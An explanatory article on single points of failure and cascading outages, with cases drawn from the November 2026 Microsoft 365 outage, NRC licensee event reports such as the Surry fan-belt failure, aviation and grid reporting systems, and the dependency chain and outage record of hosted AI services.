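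Automatic repair can also act on outdated information. After the 2023 cooling failure in Australia, Microsoft's automation approved requests that no longer applied and marked some healthy storage machines as unhealthy, which slowed the recovery.

Restarting everything at once is another common mistake. After a long power cut, refrigerators and heaters that would normally switch on at different times all start together, so demand can be well above usual. Grid operators reconnect customers in groups for this reason. Computer services have the same problem with requests that built up during an outage.

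### Containment

Engineers cannot prevent every initial failure, so they also try to limit how far one can spread. One way is isolation, which means dividing a system into sections that share as little as possible. A cascade can then disable only the section where it starts.

Isolation requires more spare capacity, because the sections cannot share load. Twelve servers in one pool can each run at up to about 92% and still handle the full load if one fails. If engineers divide them into four groups of three, the limit drops to about 67%, but a cascade would affect a quarter of the users instead of all of them. For an important service the extra servers are probably worth buying, but operators have to keep the load in each group below the limit.

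Load shedding means refusing some work so that the rest can continue. When one of three servers running at 70% fails, the other two have 2.1 servers' worth of work and can do at most 2.0. They could keep going by refusing about 5% of requests, or somewhat more to keep queues short. The task force on the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider collapse. The blackout interrupted about 61,800 megawatts, roughly 40 times as much. Operators find it hard to order a deliberate power cut before they can see the danger, particularly if no alarm has sounded.

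Rate limits restrict how much any one sender can send, and they can also restrict retries. In the database example, if retries could add no more than 10% to programs' normal traffic, the load after the network fault would be 770 requests a second instead of 1,400, and the database would recover. A limit on connection attempts from each remote site might have kept the El Dorado flood local, but only if the equipment enforcing it could discard the excess attempts with little processing.

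In a staged rollout, engineers change a few machines first and check for problems before continuing. This limits harm only if the first machines are isolated from the rest. In the FAA's router replacement, only 69 new routers were operating, fewer than 2% of the more than 3,600 planned conversions, but the damage was not contained because a single router could affect the whole network.

A staged rollout also depends on the software that carries out the stages. Microsoft's 2020 sign-in outage began with an update meant for an internal test group. Because of a hidden defect, the deployment system sent the update to every group at the same time. Engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but the automatic rollback failed because the deployment system's own data had become corrupted. They had to bypass the system and repair the service by hand.

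### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

The day before the ground stop, an apparently unrelated failure tested several of these defences at once. Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not open their mailboxes for nearly 24 hours. Some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

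The failure was in a gateway, a large group of servers that passes users' traffic to Microsoft's services. In July the company had begun installing a fix that contained a defect. Under certain loads, tasks inside a server queued for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker ones. The company introduced the fix in stages over several weeks, and the rollout worked as intended. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble because the conditions that would expose the defect had not yet arisen.

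The Microsoft 365 outage on 12 November arose from a combination of ordinary events. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs so that many services can switch from one to the other. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, switched to the gateway that Exchange Online used. An unrelated problem had already taken nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity out of service, leaving each remaining server with about 16% more work. Microsoft says the lost capacity would have been harmless on its own. With the Teams traffic added and American demand at its daily peak, servers began to fail.

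Traffic management, which normally protects users from broken servers, then spread the failure by moving users to working servers, which made those more likely to fail. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, and the backup arrangements for Teams had helped to bring down email.

The gateway consists of thousands of capacity units divided among regions, with barriers between them that should have contained the failure. The barriers did not hold because of what Microsoft called "a separate issue", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. As a result, a bug that made servers fail led to a global outage. Nobody seems to have known that the isolation was defective, which makes it a latent failure. A test that deliberately overloaded one region might have revealed the defect.

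The outage then persisted like a metastable failure. Servers that came back were "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic and became unresponsive again", Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote in a statement carried by ABC Audio's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Engineers took about three hours to establish that the main problem was the number of missing servers, not a surge in traffic, according to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write an update that restored the old code. They then had to take groups of servers out of service, restart them, apply the update, restart them again and return them to use.

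Retries helped here. Mail servers normally keep trying to deliver a message for a limited time, which Microsoft extended from 24 to 48 hours. Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost.

Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could stop using the faulty gateway, so they recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not. For email, the gateway as a whole was a single point of failure, even though it contained thousands of units and Microsoft had a second gateway of a different design.

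Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity and change how it distributes traffic after a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Smaller zones would limit the damage from the next hidden defect if each zone has enough spare capacity and traffic management does not move the overload from one zone to another.

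## What event reports record of single failures and cascades

Most of the public information about the November 2026 outages is what the companies and officials involved chose to publish. American nuclear operators have less choice, because federal regulations require them to telephone the NRC within hours of certain events (10 CFR 50.72) and follow up with a written licensee event report (10 CFR 50.73). Thousands of these reports are public, but the reporting criteria exclude many failures that would be relevant to finding single points of failure.

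### From the phone call to the written report

At 6:19 p.m. on 27 May 2023, a lightning arrester failed on a transformer at Prairie Island, a nuclear plant in Minnesota. The transformer shut off, which tripped the turbine and then the reactor, so the arrester was a single point of failure for power generation.

Operators called the NRC at 7:20 p.m. to report the reactor trip and an "unusual event", the lowest class of emergency. At 12:45 a.m. they added that the auxiliary feedwater system had started. According to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, operators must report a declared emergency within one hour and an unplanned reactor trip within four hours. They usually have eight hours to report the start of a safety system such as auxiliary feedwater.

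As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* still required the written report within 60 days of the event's discovery. The operator must describe the event clearly enough that someone who knows nuclear plants, but not that particular one, can understand it. The report must give the cause and failure mode of each failed component, if known, along with its manufacturer and model. It must also list other equipment that could have done the same job.

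Discovery can come much later than the event. A 2024 supplement to the NRC's reporting guidelines clarified when the reporting period starts for degraded or unanalysed conditions. If engineers need an evaluation to tell whether a condition is serious, the period starts when they finish it. In one of the NRC's examples, tests at a plant suggest 12 possible fuel leaks in addition to four confirmed ones. Further tests rule out the 12, so the operator has nothing to report. Waiting for the evaluation prevents false alarms, but a slow evaluation delays the report of a real problem.

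Under the same guidance, operators must report the discovery that a system required to survive any single failure would not have done so, even if nothing has broken. Reports can therefore include single points of failure in safety systems that have not yet caused any harm.

The rules for phone calls may soon change, or may already have changed. When the NRC introduced the calls in 1980, operators had to report 12 types of event within an hour. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to drop all the calls about non-emergencies. The NRC's draft *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* describes a compromise that would remove six of the requirements and save about $3.7 million net over the period studied. The NRC has since merged that proposal into a broader rule. Its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave the staff's estimated publication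 date for the final rule as 23 November 2026.

Fewer phone calls would probably do little harm to long-term learning. Several industry commenters told the NRC that written licensee event reports were among their primary sources of operating experience, according to the Federal Register (2021). But if the same part failed at three plants in one week, the NRC could learn of it from phone calls that week, whereas the written reports might take two months.

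### Which failures operators must report

Event reports cover any part that trips the reactor, however minor. During a test at the Farley plant in Alabama in 2021, someone entered wrong data in the software for a generator's exciter, and the turbine and reactor tripped. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania in 2022, the plug of a drain valve separated from its stem, and operators had to trip the reactor by hand.

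Safety systems spend most of their time on standby, so their failures seldom trip anything. Three other criteria in the regulation cover them:

| Criterion | What operators must report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a safety function | An event that could have stopped a system from performing its safety function | A system's only pump will not start |
| Common cause | One cause that disabled two independent trains of one system, or at least one train in each of several systems | Both cooling pumps contain the wrong oil |
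| Trains in different systems | One cause that could have defeated trains in two or more systems | A cooling pump and a diesel generator have relays from the same bad batch |

The last criterion exempts ordinary wear, as well as shared dependencies in the approved design.

Under the first criterion, whether a broken pump must be reported depends on whether its system loses its function. Many boiling water reactors have a single high-pressure injection pump to keep the core covered after a small leak. If that pump fails, the system loses its function and the operator must report it, even though other systems could cool the core and the plant's licence allows some time for repairs.

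If the system has two pumps and one fails in the same way, the operator usually does not have to report it. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts individual component failures from the first criterion if redundant equipment in the same system was operable and available. This exemption makes sense if the reports are meant to tell the NRC about lost functions, but it makes them a poor source for counting broken pumps.

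### What the exemption hides

The beta-factor model needs both single and double failures to estimate how often redundant components fail together. In the earlier example, 190 single failures and 5 double failures gave a β of 5%. Suppose that operators had to report all 5 double failures but only 19 of the single ones, because the other 171 were exempt. An analyst who had only the reports would calculate:

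β = 10 / (10 + 19) = 34%

The estimate is almost seven times too high, even though every report is accurate. Comparing plants this way would also be misleading, because a plant that repairs single failures quickly would report fewer of them and so appear to have a higher β.

The exemption can also leave near misses unreported. If the wrong oil disables one pump and a mechanic notices before putting it in the other, the plant has come close to losing both. The operator may not have to report this, because the second pump stayed available.

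Operators still send many of these failures to an industry database, now called the Industry Reporting and Information System. The database is not public, but Idaho National Laboratory uses such data in its work for the NRC, so the exemption hides more from the public than from the regulator's analysts. Many of the database's entries do not give a cause.

### The fan belts at Surry

The Surry plant in Virginia has a room of electrical switchgear that supplies power to the safety equipment of its Unit 1 reactor. Two coolers keep the room from overheating. Each can cool the room alone and has its own power source. Rubber belts drive their fans.

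In 2021 the plant ordered more of the belts it had used for years, a type called Grip Notch. The manufacturer had discontinued them, and the vendor sent a similar type called Torq Titan without telling the plant, as the purchase order required. Virginia Electric and Power Company's *Licensee Event Report* (2022) gives this sequence of events, in which the coolers have the numbers 6 and 7:

| Date in 2022 | Cooler 7 | Cooler 6 |
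|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Gets the new belts but stays on standby | Still has the old belts |
| 14 September | Goes into service | Still has the old belts |
| 15 September | Running | Gets the new belts |
| 16 September | A belt comes off; gets another new set | Has the new belts |
| 17 September | Has the new belts | Belts fail; gets another new set |
| 18 September | Belts fail; gets another new set | Has the new belts |
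| 19 September | Belts fail; gets old belts, which work | Declared inoperable |
| 22 September | Working | Returns to service with old belts |

Mechanics first suspected they had misaligned the belts. On 18 September they checked the alignment with a laser and ran cooler 7 for four hours before returning it to service. Its belts failed the next day. Someone found an old set and compared the two types side by side only after that failure.

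This was a common-cause failure because neither cooler damaged the other. It was also a latent failure for the 47 days that cooler 7 sat on standby with the wrong belts. A short test would probably have missed the problem because the belts usually lasted 24 to 48 hours, far less than the 30 days the coolers must be able to run after an accident.

The company sent its report on 11 November, 53 days after it identified the wrong belts. It cited three criteria:

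- The plant had operated in a condition its licence prohibited. The licence allowed seven days with one cooler out of action and one hour with both, and the plant had exceeded both limits without knowing it.
- The plant had lost a safety function, because neither cooler could have run for the required 30 days while both had the wrong belts.
- A single cause had disabled two independent trains of one system.

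The exemption for individual component failures did not apply because the redundant cooler had the same belts. If someone had noticed the wrong belts on cooler 7 and replaced them within a week of 29 July, cooler 6 would have been working throughout, the plant would have stayed within its seven-day limit, and the company would probably not have had to report anything. But the wrong belts would still have been in the warehouse under the right part number, and someone could later have installed them on cooler 6.

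The company gave separate dates for the two coolers' failures and did not mention that both had ever been stopped at once. NRC inspectors later reported in *Surry Power Station* (2023) that both were out of action at the same time on 16 September. Workers set up portable fans within 15 minutes, and the room warmed by 2.7 degrees in about two hours. At that rate, it would have taken about 29 hours to reach its design limit.

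The two accounts also differ on the cause. The company attributed the event to the vendor's substitution and listed its own "missed opportunities" as a contributing factor. It wrote that the belts had passed inspection on arrival and that their main dimensions were within tolerance. The NRC found that the plant's staff had several times noticed discrepancies, including in the dimensions, when inspecting deliveries. The supply department had recommended asking the vendor about them, but nobody followed up. Maintenance workers then fitted the belts without doing the required check that they were the correct parts.

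The regulation requires a report to list earlier similar events only at the same plant, and the company reported none at Surry in the past three years. At North Anna, another of the company's nuclear plants, drive belts had come off a control-room air handler. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced that failure to pulleys workers had installed badly in November 2020, so knowing about it would not have revealed the wrong belts at Surry. But an analyst studying belt failures would have to know to look for the North Anna failure.

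### How reports become statistics

Each licensee event report has a form with boxes for the reporting criteria and a line of codes for each failed component. The Surry form has one such line, which lists the component as a fan, the system as control room and switchgear ventilation, and the cause as "A", for personnel error. Someone who searched only the component codes would find one broken fan. The common-cause box shows that the problem went beyond one fan, but the analyst has to read the text to learn about the belts.

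In the 1980s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory addressed this problem by having people break each narrative into a sequence of coded steps, linked by cause and effect. Users could then search for cascades as well as broken parts, but the coding took much more work than ticking a box.

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the NRC's common-cause failure database, which draws on both licensee event reports and the industry's component records. Its analysts rate how badly each component failed, how close together in time the failures were, and how likely they were to have had the same cause. If one pump failed completely, the second was half-degraded (0.5), the failures were close together (1), and the analyst was only half sure of a shared cause (0.5), the event would count as:

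1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a double failure

Four such events would add up to one full double failure. This lets analysts use ambiguous reports that they would otherwise have to accept or reject outright, but a decimal in the final statistics may then depend on one person's reading of a few paragraphs.

Since 1979, analysts in the accident sequence precursor programme have used event reports to estimate how close individual events came to damaging a reactor core. For an event such as a loss of grid power, they enter what happened into the plant's risk model and calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that core damage would have followed.

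In a simplified example, a plant loses grid power and one of its two diesel generators has failed. The other has a 3% chance of failing from its own faults. If it does, operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. If the first generator's failure could not have affected the second, the conditional core damage probability is:

0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

If the analyst does not know why the first generator failed and assumes a β of 5%, the second generator's chance of failure rises to nearly 8% and the result rises to about 0.008. The cause given in the report can therefore change the result by a factor of more than two.

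In August 2020 a windstorm cut grid power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The diesel generators worked and the core was not damaged, but the NRC calculated that the probability of core damage given the event was about 8 in 10,000. The NRC's precursor programme counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

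When equipment was out of action but no accident began, as at Surry, analysts instead calculate how much the risk rose while the problem lasted. The NRC did this as part of its inspection, separately from the precursor programme. It added the risk from the 51 days when only one cooler was inoperable to the risk from the 4 days when both were:

(51/55 × 4.585 × 10⁻⁷) + 4.668 × 10⁻⁷ = 8.92 × 10⁻⁷

The four days with both coolers inoperable contributed slightly more risk than the other 51 days, when only one was inoperable. Per day, having both inoperable was about 14 times as risky.

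The total was just below 1 in a million, the NRC's upper limit for a finding of "very low safety significance". The analyst assumed, based on judgement, that workers would have an even chance of fixing a cooler within eight hours, and considered this conservative because workers had replaced a belt in less than four hours on 16 September. Without credit for repairs, the total would have been 1.88 × 10⁻⁶, over the limit. The assumption seems reasonable, but the calculation is far less precise than the three digits in 8.92 suggest.

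Trends in the number of reports can also mislead. In 2000 the NRC dropped several categories of reportable event, so a fall in reports after that date could reflect the new rules as much as safer plants. Trends in the rate of a well-defined event, such as reactor trips per year of operation, are more reliable because operators have to report nearly every such event.

### Confidential reports in aviation

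On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

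The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the job with its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The FAA also promises not to fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days. The promise doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

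Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent in more than two million reports. Many describe events in which nothing broke and nobody was hurt, such as a misheard altitude. A mandatory system that required reports only when a function was lost would miss most of these. It would also miss a case where a mechanic nearly fitted the wrong part to a second engine, which a mechanic who wants protection from a fine has good reason to report.

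NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. Reports may surge because a problem has become more common, or because a union newsletter has reminded its members about the protection from fines. Investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter for more detail, and NASA generally does not verify the accounts. The system is best at revealing that a problem exists. Finding out how common it is requires other data, such as flight recordings.

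### Disturbance reports on the power grid

American grid operators must notify the Department of Energy within hours of major disturbances, such as an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes. Like the nuclear phone calls, these notices are mainly meant to alert the government to an emergency while it is happening.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's reliability body, also collects more routine data. Transmission companies must report automatic outages of high-voltage lines and transformers, including many that no customer notices, and classify how each outage relates to others. When a line trips alone, the outage is single-mode. If lightning hits a tower and trips both of its lines, the outages are common-mode. If one line trips because another did, its outage is dependent-mode. Analysts can use these categories to count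 isolated failures, common-cause failures and cascades separately.

Companies also have to report how many times their protective relays operated in total and how many times they operated wrongly or not at all, so readers can calculate a failure rate. Readers cannot calculate one for a two-train safety system from licensee event reports, because these leave out most single failures and do not count successful starts.

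Grid companies do not necessarily report failures more honestly. They assign the categories themselves, and NERC can penalise companies that break its reliability standards, so a company may be reluctant to admit that it set a relay wrongly. To encourage openness, NERC asks companies to analyse many disturbances voluntarily and publishes the lessons without naming the companies involved. The published lessons warn other companies, but the anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to check the explanations.

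The grid's approach is the most useful of the three for finding single points of failure, because it records small failures and how they are connected. It works partly because transmission lines are numerous and similar. A reactor's safety systems vary more, and operators would need a lot of time to count every failed part and successful test.

### What operators leave out

The operator decides whether an event meets the reporting criteria and writes the explanation. Some events that should be reported probably are not. In 2011, the NRC's inspector general found that some nuclear operators did not report defective components, as a separate rule requires, unless the same event also required a licensee event report. Other plants that had bought the same part could therefore remain unaware of a defect that one plant had caught in time.

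The NRC permanently stations inspectors at each nuclear plant, and they can read the operator's internal list of problems. Failing to report an event is itself a violation. A serious event would therefore be hard to hide. Under-reporting is more likely to affect borderline cases and faults found before they did any harm, which are often the cases that would reveal a shared weakness early.

A larger problem is that operators assign the causes of their own failures. An operator that expects inspectors to read its report has some reason to emphasise a supplier's mistake over its own. There is no evidence that this affected the Surry report, which admitted that staff had missed chances to spot the belts. But whether a plant blames its supplier or its own inspections may affect whether it looks for a new supplier or checks every other part more carefully. The company planned to do both, and the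 NRC's account gives stronger support for the extra checks.

Some narratives also identify the first broken part without explaining why it failed. In its summary of the Prairie Island event, the operator gave the failed lightning arrester as the direct cause and said that it had sent the arrester to a laboratory. Other plants with the same model need to know whether it failed from age, a manufacturing defect or bad installation. Laboratory work may take longer than 60 days, however, and the regulation requires causes only "if known". Operators can file a supplement later, but an analyst who reads only the first version will not learn why the arrester failed.

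### Extracting causes with language models

Reading thousands of narratives takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Sohag and colleagues (2024), some of them at Idaho National Laboratory, compiled 20,129 text samples from licensee event reports and built a tool for labeling causes and effects in them by hand. A deep-learning model then identified which passages described a causal relationship, and a set of rules picked out the cause and the effect.

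In principle, software could join such pairs into the kind of sequence that people at Oak Ridge once coded by hand, but joining them is harder than finding them. A report may call the same part "the belt", "1-VS-AC-7" and "the failed component" in different places, and the software has to recognise that these mentions refer to one failure. One wrong link can also make two independent failures look like a cascade.

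Tikayat Ray and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on about 10,000 narratives from NASA's aviation reporting system. They compared the human-factors problems it identified, such as confusion or distraction, with those that NASA's analysts had recorded. About three in five of the problems ChatGPT identified matched the analysts' list (a precision of 0.61). The analysts may have missed or chosen not to record some of the others. Newer models would probably do better, but the result is a reason to check a sample by hand before using such output to count causes.

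Even perfect extraction would recover only what the operator wrote. From the company's report on Surry, a program could extract that the vendor had substituted the belts and that both coolers had failed as a result. The facts that workers had skipped a check and that both coolers had stopped at once appear only in the NRC's inspection report. Researchers could test for such gaps by running the same program on both kinds of report for a few hundred events and counting how often the causes differ.

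## The chain of dependencies behind an AI service

A hosted language model runs on its provider's machines, and people reach it over the internet. Each request passes through a chain of other components before reaching the model. If any of them fails, the model itself can seem to the user to have stopped working. Many of the outages that companies have publicly explained began in one of these components.

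### The path of a request

The table follows a question typed into a typical chatbot. Providers arrange these parts differently and may combine some of them.

| Part | What it does | Replicated | Shared by the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Turns the service's name into a network address | Many servers | The address records |
| Edge network | Accepts the connection near the user and filters out attacks | Sites around the world | Software and settings files |
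| Login | Checks who the user is | Many servers | The user database |
| Rate limiter | Refuses requests from anyone who has sent too many | Many servers | The limits, and often the counters |
| Router | Chooses which machines will answer | Many servers | The routing rules |
| Safety filter | Checks questions and answers for prohibited content | Many copies | The filter's design and rules |
| Inference engine | Runs the model | Many copies | The software version and settings |
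| Accelerator group | Does the model's arithmetic on specialised chips | Many groups | The chip design and low-level software |
| Storage | Holds the model and users' conversations | Several copies of the data | The storage software |
| Power and cooling | Keeps the machines running | Spare units at each site | The site and its grid connection |

Every part of the service has copies, but anything the copies share can still be a single point of failure, and a diagram of the servers would not show it.

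If a request needs all ten parts, they are in series. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the availability of the service is:

0.999¹⁰ = 0.990, or 99.0%

That is about 3.6 days of downtime a year, although each part alone is down for less than nine hours.

Suppose the provider starts with one copy of each of these parts and adds a second. If the copies failed independently, the whole chain would be down for about 5 minutes a year. If 10% of failures affect both copies (β = 0.1), it would be down for nearly 9 hours a year, almost all of it because of those shared failures.

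The series formula is too pessimistic when a failure removes only part of the service. Losing the store of old conversations, for example, does not necessarily stop new ones. But people can easily underestimate how much depends on a part. When two incompatible configurations broke ChatGPT's authentication on 19 August 2026, some people who had already signed in also got errors because, as OpenAI (2026) explained, the same systems verify their requests.

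### The edge network

Many companies pay a provider to run their edge network, so rival services can depend on the same provider. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, one of the largest such providers, caused error pages on ChatGPT, Claude, X and many other sites.

According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, its engineers had changed the permissions on a database. A query then began returning duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to tell automated visitors from people. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed.

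Cloudflare produced a new version of the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. At first only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This made engineers suspect an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

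Cloudflare has sites in hundreds of cities, but they all received the same file. β was close to 1 for this fault, as it was for the flight plan that stopped both of NATS's computers. The machines running the AI models were working, but many users could not reach them.

An AI company can also cause this kind of failure itself. In September 2025, wrong settings in ChatGPT's protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a site) kept browsers from loading some of the page's code. OpenAI estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to show responses during the roughly three-hour incident.

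On 23 July 2026, a failed maintenance job at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service recovered after three and a half hours. The provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks then disrupted the network again, and full recovery took until the afternoon, according to OpenAI.

### Login and routing

Login is a particularly important shared part because several products often use the same login system. Users who cannot log in cannot use a model, even if it has spare capacity. On 20 April 2026, ChatGPT became unavailable to some users, and OpenAI reported that people also had trouble logging in to both its coding tool Codex and its developer platform.

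The database behind the login service can be a weak point even when it has copies. On 19 July, a cloud provider's maintenance made one region's copy of a database unavailable, and an internal identity service depended on that copy. OpenAI reported that some people could not load or continue conversations until engineers redirected traffic to other regions, which could still handle it.

Retries made two other outages worse. On 3 February, a configuration change put an unexpected type of data into a critical part of the software and broke ChatGPT's login. Most regions recovered within 51 minutes, but OpenAI says retries slowed recovery in one region, and full recovery took nearly three hours. The next day, maintenance briefly took a copy of a database offline, and retries between OpenAI's internal services increased the load on what remained.

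A router can overload healthy machines. On 14 July, a change to ChatGPT's web routing sent traffic to a smaller part of the available capacity, which became overloaded. OpenAI reversed the change after about 40 minutes. Rate limiters can also do harm by rejecting legitimate requests. During an outage on 2 June, Codex users received the error code for sending too many requests, which OpenAI acknowledged was incorrect.

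In these examples, spare accelerators would not have protected against several kinds of outage. The examples cannot establish which part fails most often, because companies choose which outages to explain.

### Why one broken machine can stop a large model

Many large models do not fit on one accelerator chip. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned during training), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least ten, and more in practice because each accelerator also needs room for the conversations in progress. If a machine holds eight accelerators, engineers have to spread the model over at least two machines.

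Engineers commonly divide the model in two ways, which they often combine. In tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds a slice of every layer, and the accelerators combine their partial results before starting the next layer. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds several complete layers and passes its output to the accelerator with the next ones. With either method, every accelerator in the group is normally needed to produce even one word of the answer. If one breaks, part of the model is missing and the other accelerators cannot continue.

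The machines in a group are therefore in series. If each machine fails once every 1,000 hours on average, a model that fits on one machine stops about every six weeks, while a model spread over four machines stops every 250 hours, or about every ten days. The three working machines then sit idle until a replacement has joined the group and loaded its share of the model. The group may also lose the intermediate results for the conversations it was handling, and the engine then has to process those conversations again from the beginning.

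A popular model runs on many groups of machines, each with a complete copy of the model, so one broken machine does not stop the service. It does disable its whole group, however. With 100 machines in 25 groups of four, one failure removes 4% of the capacity, instead of the 1% it would remove if every machine could work alone. The other groups can take over if they have spare capacity. A model that few customers use may have only one group, and each machine in that group is then a single point of failure for the model.

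*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives some evidence of how often this matters, by classifying 156 severe incidents on Microsoft's system for running AI models. Broken machines caused about 19% of the 31 infrastructure failures. Another 18% were failures of an MPI ring, in which machines pass data to one another in a circle, so one break can stop them all. Together these were 11 or 12 incidents, or about 7% of the 156. The usual remedy was to restart the machines or move their work elsewhere, which required spare accelerators.

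### The control plane

The machines that answer requests make up the data plane. The control plane is the software that configures them, schedules their work and determines where traffic goes. A provider can have thousands of machines in the data plane and still depend on one control plane, because it controls every machine.

According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the company's outage of 11 December 2024 began after engineers installed a new monitoring service meant to improve reliability. OpenAI ran hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. The service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive queries to that cluster's control plane, and each query took more work in larger clusters.

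If each of the N machines in a cluster sends a query that takes work proportional to N, the total load is proportional to N². A test cluster a tenth the size of a real one would therefore have only a hundredth of the load. OpenAI had tested the change on a smaller scale and found no problem, but the change overwhelmed the control planes of most of its large clusters.

The data plane could have run for a while without the control plane, but its programs found each other through an internal name lookup that depended on the control plane. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses it had used recently. These copies kept the service working for about 20 minutes, which hid the problem while the change spread to more clusters. When the copies expired, the programs could no longer find each other.

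Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they could not remove the monitoring service without the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. They eventually regained access by making clusters smaller, blocking some queries and giving the control planes more capacity. ChatGPT, the developer interface (API) and the video generator Sora were badly affected, and full recovery took more than four hours.

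OpenAI said it would reduce the data plane's dependence on the control plane and give engineers emergency access. It also planned to release such changes in stages with better monitoring.

A similar weakness caused problems again on 25 July 2026. A configuration update included routing changes that were incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. The service could not retrieve user data, so authentication failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers restored the old configuration after about 50 minutes and tried to block the new one, but this safeguard had a latent failure. According to OpenAI, an undetected bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly, and the system automatically reinstalled the bad configuration an hour and a half later.

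Configuration mistakes also outnumbered broken machines in Microsoft's data. Ranganathan and colleagues put 25 incidents in a separate category for model configuration, most of which involved missing or wrong headers (the labels attached to a request). Misconfigured deployment templates caused about 8 more. Configuration mistakes therefore accounted for about 33 of the 156 incidents, or roughly a fifth, while broken machines accounted for about 6.

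### What failed in Microsoft's 156 incidents

Ranganathan and colleagues studied all the incidents from April to June 2025 that Microsoft had rated 2 or 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the most critical and 4 the least. They excluded incidents rated 0 or 1, so the figures may leave out the largest outages. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause. When the researchers had 31 of the incidents sorted again, about 90% of the labels matched.

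| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Requests that timed out |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems while releasing changes |

The 60% does not mean that the engine software was usually broken. Timeouts made up 40% of the engine category and exhausted resources another 29%, while crashes accounted for only 12%. A timeout often means that the available accelerators had too much work, which is as much a capacity or routing problem as an engine problem. The researchers also assigned each incident to only one category, using the first cause mentioned in its summary when there were several. An overload that began with a bad routing rule could therefore be counted in either category.

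Some requests timed out even though every part was working as designed. The engine produced a correct answer, but only after the front end had timed out. Microsoft's engineers changed the system to send long answers piece by piece, which kept the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025. The researchers chose this customer as an illustration but report similar improvements for others.

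Automatic monitoring detected 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. The router sometimes kept sending requests to engines that could not serve them, which suggests that checking only whether a machine is switched on is not enough.

Nearly half of the incidents needed only monitoring until they cleared up. About 28% needed an urgent change to code or configuration, which took much longer than rerouting traffic or restarting a machine. Almost all (96%) affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model, which is good evidence that Microsoft usually contained failures. The study covered only the system that runs the models, so it provides little evidence about failures in login or the edge network.

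### Which services failed together

Outsiders can measure a service's availability from its public status page, where the provider records its own outages. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri et al., 2025) does this for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. The records start between 2021 and October 2023, depending on the service, and run to the end of August 2024.

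The researchers followed a common industry practice and counted a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. The last column below uses their totals but counts every minute in full:

| Service | Outages rated major | Availability, partial outages discounted | Availability, every minute counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28 of 70 | 99.66% | 99.36% |
| Claude | 2 of 30 | 99.84% | 99.50% |
| OpenAI API | 26 of 104 | 99.82% | 99.58% |
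| Anthropic API | 0 of 25 | 99.92% | 99.72% |

ChatGPT was down about twice as much as Claude with the discount, but the difference shrinks to about a quarter without it. Anthropic rated almost none of its outages as major, so much of its apparent advantage depends on how each company classifies its outages.

All four services had higher availability than the 99.0% calculated for ten parts in series. Even so, ChatGPT's discounted figure amounts to about 30 hours of downtime a year, and its full count amounts to about 56 hours.

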